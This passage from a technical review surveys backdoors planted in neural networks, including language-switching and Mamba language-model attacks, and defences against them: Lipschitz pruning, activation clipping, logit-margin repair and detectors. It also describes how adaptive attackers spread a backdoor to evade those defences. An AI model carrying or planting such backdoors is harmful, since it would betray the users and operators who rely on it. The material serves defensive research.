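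Backdoors with similar initial attack success rates (ASRs) can fade at different speeds during further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the ASR of their language-switching backdoor slowly fell. The speed depended on how they had distributed the poisoned data across training batches, even though every version started with an ASR near 100%.

### State-space models

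All the language models in these studies are transformers with skip connections throughout, so the studies show how a trigger travels along a residual stream but not whether it could reach the output without one.

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a hidden state of fixed size, which they update at each token. This changes how information moves between tokens, but Mamba keeps the skip connections between layers, so a backdoor in it would not show whether a trigger needs those connections to reach the output.

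Image classifiers built this way can learn backdoors. *BadViM* (Wu, 2025) planted one with a trigger spread over the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive. A separate study with almost the same name, *BadVim* (2024), found that processing an image in patches made attacks less effective, but that a trigger repeated in every patch had a high attack success rate even when little of the training data was poisoned. *BadScan* (2024) instead builds the backdoor into the architecture.

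No study seems to have planted a backdoor in a state-space language model by poisoning its training data. The closest is *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026), which describes short input sequences that overwrite a Mamba model's hidden state, making it lose information from earlier in the text. These sequences work on an ordinary model with no planted backdoor. The same kind of overwriting could presumably erase the trace of an earlier trigger before it affected the output.

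## Defences that weaken the trigger's passage, and their costs

A defender can interfere with a trigger's passage at three stages. Before training, a defender who controls the design and the training run can choose layers, connections or loss terms that limit the network's response to small changes. After training, a defender who has the weights can look for channels that respond too strongly and remove or restrain them, in some cases without any data. While the model is running, its operator can switch off random parts of it, hoping to lose the trigger's signal more often than the image's. This requires access to the model's internals but no training.

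### Limiting sensitivity during training

Redesigning the network has had only modest success against backdoors. The deeper DARTS cell without skip connections still had an attack success rate of 84.2%. A more direct approach would be to cap the Lipschitz constant of the whole network during training. If no layer of a plain network can amplify a difference between inputs, the network as a whole can't either.

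Capping a network's gain, the most its output can move per unit of input change, would limit a faint overlay more than a patch. A 3×3 patch on a colour image covers 27 values, and changing each by the full brightness range, from 0 to 1, moves the input by √27 ≈ 5.2. Even with gain capped at 1, the patch could shift the gap between two class scores by up to √2 × 5.2 ≈ 7.3. An overlay that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 of 255 brightness levels moves the input by only 1.7, and the gap by at most 2.5. The cap also shrinks the gaps between classes on ordinary images, so it isn't obvious that either trigger would fail.

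Nobody seems to have trained a network under such a cap and measured ASR. The nearest test is in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), which compared several regularisers (extra loss terms or training rules meant to make a network generalise better). The most effective was the soft nearest-neighbour loss, which acts on how closely the network groups images of the same class. It lowered average ASR from 82% to 51%, but its results varied more between runs than those of the other regularisers.

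### Channel Lipschitz pruning

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) argues that capping the whole network's sensitivity may be too strict, because sensitivity to a trigger may come from particular channels. Its method, channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), finds those channels from the weights alone.

1. For each channel, the defender takes the filter's weights, merges them with the batch normalisation that follows, and arranges them as a matrix with one row per input channel. The matrix's largest singular value, σ, is the most it can stretch any vector.
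2. For each layer, the defender computes the mean μ and standard deviation s of these values.
3. The defender sets a channel's weights to zero if its σ exceeds μ + u·s. Zheng, Tang and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

Bounding the gain from the image to a channel would require multiplying σ by the largest gain of each earlier layer. All channels in a layer share that factor, so leaving it out doesn't change which of them stand out.

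For a convolution, σ is only an approximation. A 3×3 filter with one input channel and nine weights of 1/9 averages each pixel's neighbourhood, so it passes on a uniform grey image with a gain of 1. But its σ is √(9 × 1/81) = 1/3.

Suppose a layer has 64 channels. Thirty have a σ of 0.9, thirty have 1.1, and the four that detect the trigger have 3. The mean is 1.125 and the standard deviation is 0.49. With u = 3, the threshold is 2.6, so the defender removes only the four trigger channels. Raising u to 5 raises the threshold to 3.6, which leaves the trigger channels in place.

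The table shows the results for ResNet-18. Each cell gives BA and then ASR, in percent. The input-aware and sample-specific attacks both generate a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | Tiny ImageNet before | Tiny ImageNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 93.86 / 100 | 93.46 / 1.38 | 62.99 / 99.89 | 62.94 / 0.61 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.60 / 93.89 | 93.69 / 1.06 | not tested | not tested |
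| TrojanNN | 94.06 / 100 | 93.54 / 2.06 | 64.09 / 99.99 | 63.86 / 0.77 |
| Label-consistent | 93.14 / 100 | 91.89 / 2.84 | 64.94 / 84.74 | 64.71 / 0.41 |
| Blended | 94.17 / 99.62 | 94.07 / 1.90 | 63.30 / 99.70 | 63.12 / 0.74 |
| Input-aware | 93.87 / 97.91 | 92.78 / 9.88 | 61.40 / 98.28 | 59.09 / 8.70 |
| WaNet | 94.50 / 99.67 | 94.06 / 0.56 | 60.76 / 99.92 | 59.52 / 1.57 |
| Sample-specific | not tested | not tested | 66.51 / 99.78 | 63.49 / 0.42 |

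For 2022 these were remarkable results for a method that uses no images. (The paper gives the default poisoning rate as 10%, but most of the CIFAR-10 figures reappear in a second table under 1%, so one of the labels is probably wrong.)

The pruned ResNets kept all their skip connections. When the defender zeroes a channel in a block's last convolution, the skip connection still copies the same-numbered channel from the block's input to its output. The trigger stopped working anyway, which suggests that the backdoor relied on the residual branches to detect or amplify the trigger. Pruning may also have removed detectors in the earliest layers, so that little of the trigger's signal reached the skip connections.

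With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the method also worked on VGG and on SENet, which adds learned channel weights to a network. The best threshold for VGG-16 was about nine standard deviations above the mean, which didn't work for the other architectures. A u between 3 and 4 generally worked for all the architectures. At least for this one attack, the backdoor in a plain network was in channels far above the mean.

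### Where the outlier rule breaks down

In the 64-channel example, suppose the attacker uses eight equally strong trigger channels instead of four. The mean rises to 1.25 and the standard deviation to 0.67, so the threshold for u = 3 becomes 3.25 and the defender removes nothing. More generally, in any set of numbers, at most one in 1 + u² can lie u standard deviations or more above the mean. CLP can therefore remove at most a tenth of a layer's channels with u = 3, and at most one in 26 with u = 5.

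Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, point out that in the original paper's plots, most channels respond to the trigger at least a little, and the channels don't form two distinct clusters. They take this as a sign that pruning may not be the best strategy.

*BadCLIP* (2023) describes a backdoor in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reports that CLP can't remove it while keeping accuracy high. CLP also failed on the InceptionNeXt network that Xu and colleagues tested, even when the attacker hadn't tried to spread the backdoor.

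As published, the method prunes only convolution layers, so it would leave in place a backdoor that an attacker had written into the fully connected layers, as Choudhary and colleagues did. It also wouldn't find a fixed detector like the one Langford and colleagues built into the architecture, which left the trained weights identical to those of a clean network.

### Capping a channel's output

A defender can also keep every channel and limit how large its activations can get. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) replaces each activation h with min(h, z), where z is a cap for that unit. Using a small clean dataset, the defender chooses caps that preserve the class scores on clean images while reducing the largest lead that any class can gain over the others on any input. The defender does not need to detect a backdoor first.

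*Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) gives a first-order argument for why clipping activations should work. Once a unit reaches its cap, its derivative is zero, so the trigger can't raise its output any further. If a channel never exceeds 4 on clean images and the trigger drives it to 20, a cap of 5 removes three-quarters of its output. But if the trigger raises 100 channels by 0.5 each and they all stay within their usual range, the caps have no effect. Like CLP, clipping therefore depends on the backdoor being concentrated in a few channels.

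Dunnett and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the method for not showing how much of the activation the caps cut off, or whether triggered images return to their true class. A defender may also lack clean images for setting the caps. *PAD-FT* (2024) instead sets them using images in the poisoned training set that look clean, and also fine-tunes the network.

### Switching parts off at random

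The best available test indicates that the trigger's signal is less fragile than the image's, whereas defences that use random disturbance depend on it being more fragile. Li, Zhang and Ma tried several dropout rates on the fourth residual block of backdoored ResNet-34 networks. With half the outputs switched off, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.6% and ASR didn't change for any of the three attacks. With 80% switched off, accuracy was 65.6% and ASR was still at least 99.1%.

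Studies of random dropping as a backdoor defence seem to have switched off only individual outputs, not whole layers, blocks or paths. The toy residual network suggests that dropping whole branches would help little. If each of its ten blocks multiplies the patch's signal by 1.5 and the frog's by 1.4, losing three branches weakens the patch 3.4-fold and the frog 2.7-fold, so the ratio of patch to frog falls by only about a fifth.

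The same robustness may be useful for detection. *PSBD* (2024) turns on dropout during inference and examines how the predicted class shifts, to find poisoned images in the training data. The trigger still works, but the defender can discard the images that carry it. Doan and colleagues removed random tiles from the input. Unlike dropout, this can delete the patch before it reaches the network.

Attackers can also exploit random dropping itself. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a backdoor that activates when dropout switches off particular neurons, so the attacker only has to repeat a query until that happens.

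### Repairing the class scores

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest recent results. Its method works mainly on the class scores, or logits, without looking for the trigger's route, and uses clean data equal to 1% of a dataset.

1. The defender trains the network to get clean images wrong until its accuracy is near chance. This damages ordinary neurons more than backdoor ones, so the class that the damaged network favours is probably the attacker's target, c.
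2. Starting again from the original weights, the defender fine-tunes the network so that c trails the highest other score by at least 3 on every clean image from another class. The main loss term is max(0, z_c − z_other + 3), where z_c is the score for c and z_other is the highest of the other scores.
3. The defender finds the inputs to the last layer whose weights for c changed most in step 2, cuts them off, and fine-tunes briefly on clean images from all classes.

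Suppose a frog image scores 8 for "frog" and 6 for "automobile", and the trigger adds 2.5 to the "automobile" score, so "automobile" wins by 0.5. After step 2, the clean scores might be 8 and 5, and the same trigger would leave "automobile" 0.5 behind. But a trigger that added 10 would still succeed despite the wider margin, so fine-tuning must also weaken the trigger's effect. The paper's plots of the network's features support this, since triggered images move back towards their original classes.

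The table gives average percentages over nine attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning removes channels that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. Magnitude-based pruning chooses which neurons to remove by the size of their weights.

| Defence | BA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.55 | 96.80 |
| Fine-pruning | 89.26 | 24.64 |
| NAD | 89.77 | 23.15 |
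| I-BAU | 90.16 | 15.94 |
| Magnitude-based pruning | 93.21 | 3.42 |
| Logit-margin repulsion | 95.03 | 0.53 |

On an ImageNet vision transformer, logit-margin repulsion lowered the attack success rate from 99.82% to 0.91% and benign accuracy from 94.33% to 92.58%. It also worked against conditional backdoors, which stay dormant until the network is compressed. In a VGG-16 network whose backdoor activates when the weights are rounded, it lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0.54%. The method therefore worked on both VGG-16, which has no skip connections, and the transformer, whose skip connections it did not alter.

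Step 1 looks for a single target class, so an all-to-all backdoor would be hard to handle. The main text reports no test against an attacker who knows the method.

### How narrow the tests usually are

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, a November 2025 review by Abad, Krček and colleagues, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Most papers tested one to three types of model and one to five attacks, typically old ones such as BadNets and Blended. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet.

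ResNets were the most common models, so Abad and colleagues warn that defences may exploit ResNet-specific features, such as residual blocks. This concern applies to skip suppression, which Yang, Li and colleagues tested only on ResNet-18.

The review also reports new tests of about 15 defences, not including CLP, on ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-100, the defence Trap and Replace lowered ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift combined an ASR of at most 1% with useful accuracy on all four architectures. The others either left the backdoor working or ruined the network's accuracy. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably made some defences look worse than they are.

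In 122,236 experiments with 16 defences, eight attacks and four convolutional architectures, Dunnett and colleagues similarly found that the defences' performance varied considerably between settings. Most newer defences were not substantially better overall than two early ones.

### Detectors on unfamiliar architectures

A defender who can only query a model can use a detector trained on many clean and backdoored networks. The detector sends a fixed set of learned inputs to the suspect model and classifies the model by its outputs. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this works on architectures absent from the detector's training set.

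The detectors were trained on three architectures, with 256 clean and 256 backdoored networks of each, and tested on those three and three others. The table shows AUC for BadNets on GTSRB, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. MNTD is an older detector of the same kind.

| Architecture | In the detector's training set | MNTD | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | Yes | 0.97 | 0.99 |
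| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The older detector performed close to chance on every unfamiliar architecture. ArcGen adds layers that process the model's outputs before classification. These layers are trained so that a second network can't identify the architecture from the processed outputs, and so that those outputs are similar for networks with the same backdoor but different architectures. This improved detection a great deal, but unevenly. ArcGen's AUC on EfficientNetB0 ranged from 0.49 to 0.90, depending on which architectures were in the training set.

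In one of these combinations, the detector was trained only on MobileNetV2, SENet18 and ResNet-18, which all have skip connections. It reached an AUC of 0.89 on the simple convolutional network, compared with 0.53 for MNTD. Backdoors in the two kinds of network evidently have enough in common for a detector to transfer, at least in how the models respond to queries. On ImageNet, a version trained on three convolutional networks had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88 on three vision transformers.

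### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to all these defences is that an attacker can learn what the defender looks for and put the backdoor somewhere else. This is easy against CLP. Grond's spreading step already applies CLP's outlier test during training, so the finished network has few outliers.

Xu and colleagues report that Grond, which spreads the backdoor this way, also withstood five methods for detecting backdoored models, two for detecting triggered inputs, and one in which the defender controls training. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) instead ties the backdoor to the decision paths that the network uses for normal classification. Its tests include VGG19, which has no skip connections, so an attacker doesn't need them to make a backdoor harder to remove.

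Combining defences works when they fail on different backdoors. For example, pruning inactive neurons removed the DFBA backdoor, while some fine-tuning methods left it intact. If two defences each missed one backdoor in ten and their failures were independent, together they would miss one in a hundred.

Defences often don't fail independently, however. Grond's spreading step targets the signal that pruning relies on, yet the backdoor also survived fine-tuning. CLP and activation clipping both look for a few prominent channels, so they would probably miss the same backdoors. CLP would be better combined with a method that uses different evidence, such as graph inspection for routes built into the architecture or a detector that examines only the model's answers.

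### The price of each defence

Three of the repairs have results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over different sets of attacks, so small differences mean little.

| Repair | Clean data | Loss of BA | Remaining ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | None | 0.7 points | 2.8% |
| Logit-margin repulsion | 1% | 0.5 points | 0.5% |
| Skip suppression with fine-tuning | 10% | 2.6 points | 1.4% |

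Of the three defences, skip suppression reduced accuracy the most and needed the most data. For language models, CROW's consistency training needs only 100 clean examples, but it too requires access to the weights.

Defences can also lower the accuracy of a model that has no backdoor, and a defender may not know whether there is one. When Abad and colleagues tested defences on clean CIFAR-100 networks, average accuracy afterwards was 68.3% with NAD, 39.6% with I-BAU and 12.6% with Meta-Sift, which did so well on ImageNet.

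Removing skip connections before training makes deep networks hard to train, as Li and Papyan found. Deepening the DARTS cell also made it more vulnerable to wrong training labels.

The computation these defences need varies widely. CLP took 2.87 seconds on a CPU, while fine-tuning and three other repairs took 12 to 26 seconds on a GPU. On GTSRB, ArcGen needs 1,536 trained networks before it can examine a suspect network, though each check afterwards takes little computation. The 2,798 successful runs that Abad and colleagues report took more than 170 days of computing time and averaged about an hour and a half each. Some defences didn't finish within ten hours. Only about 5% of the papers they reviewed reported running time.
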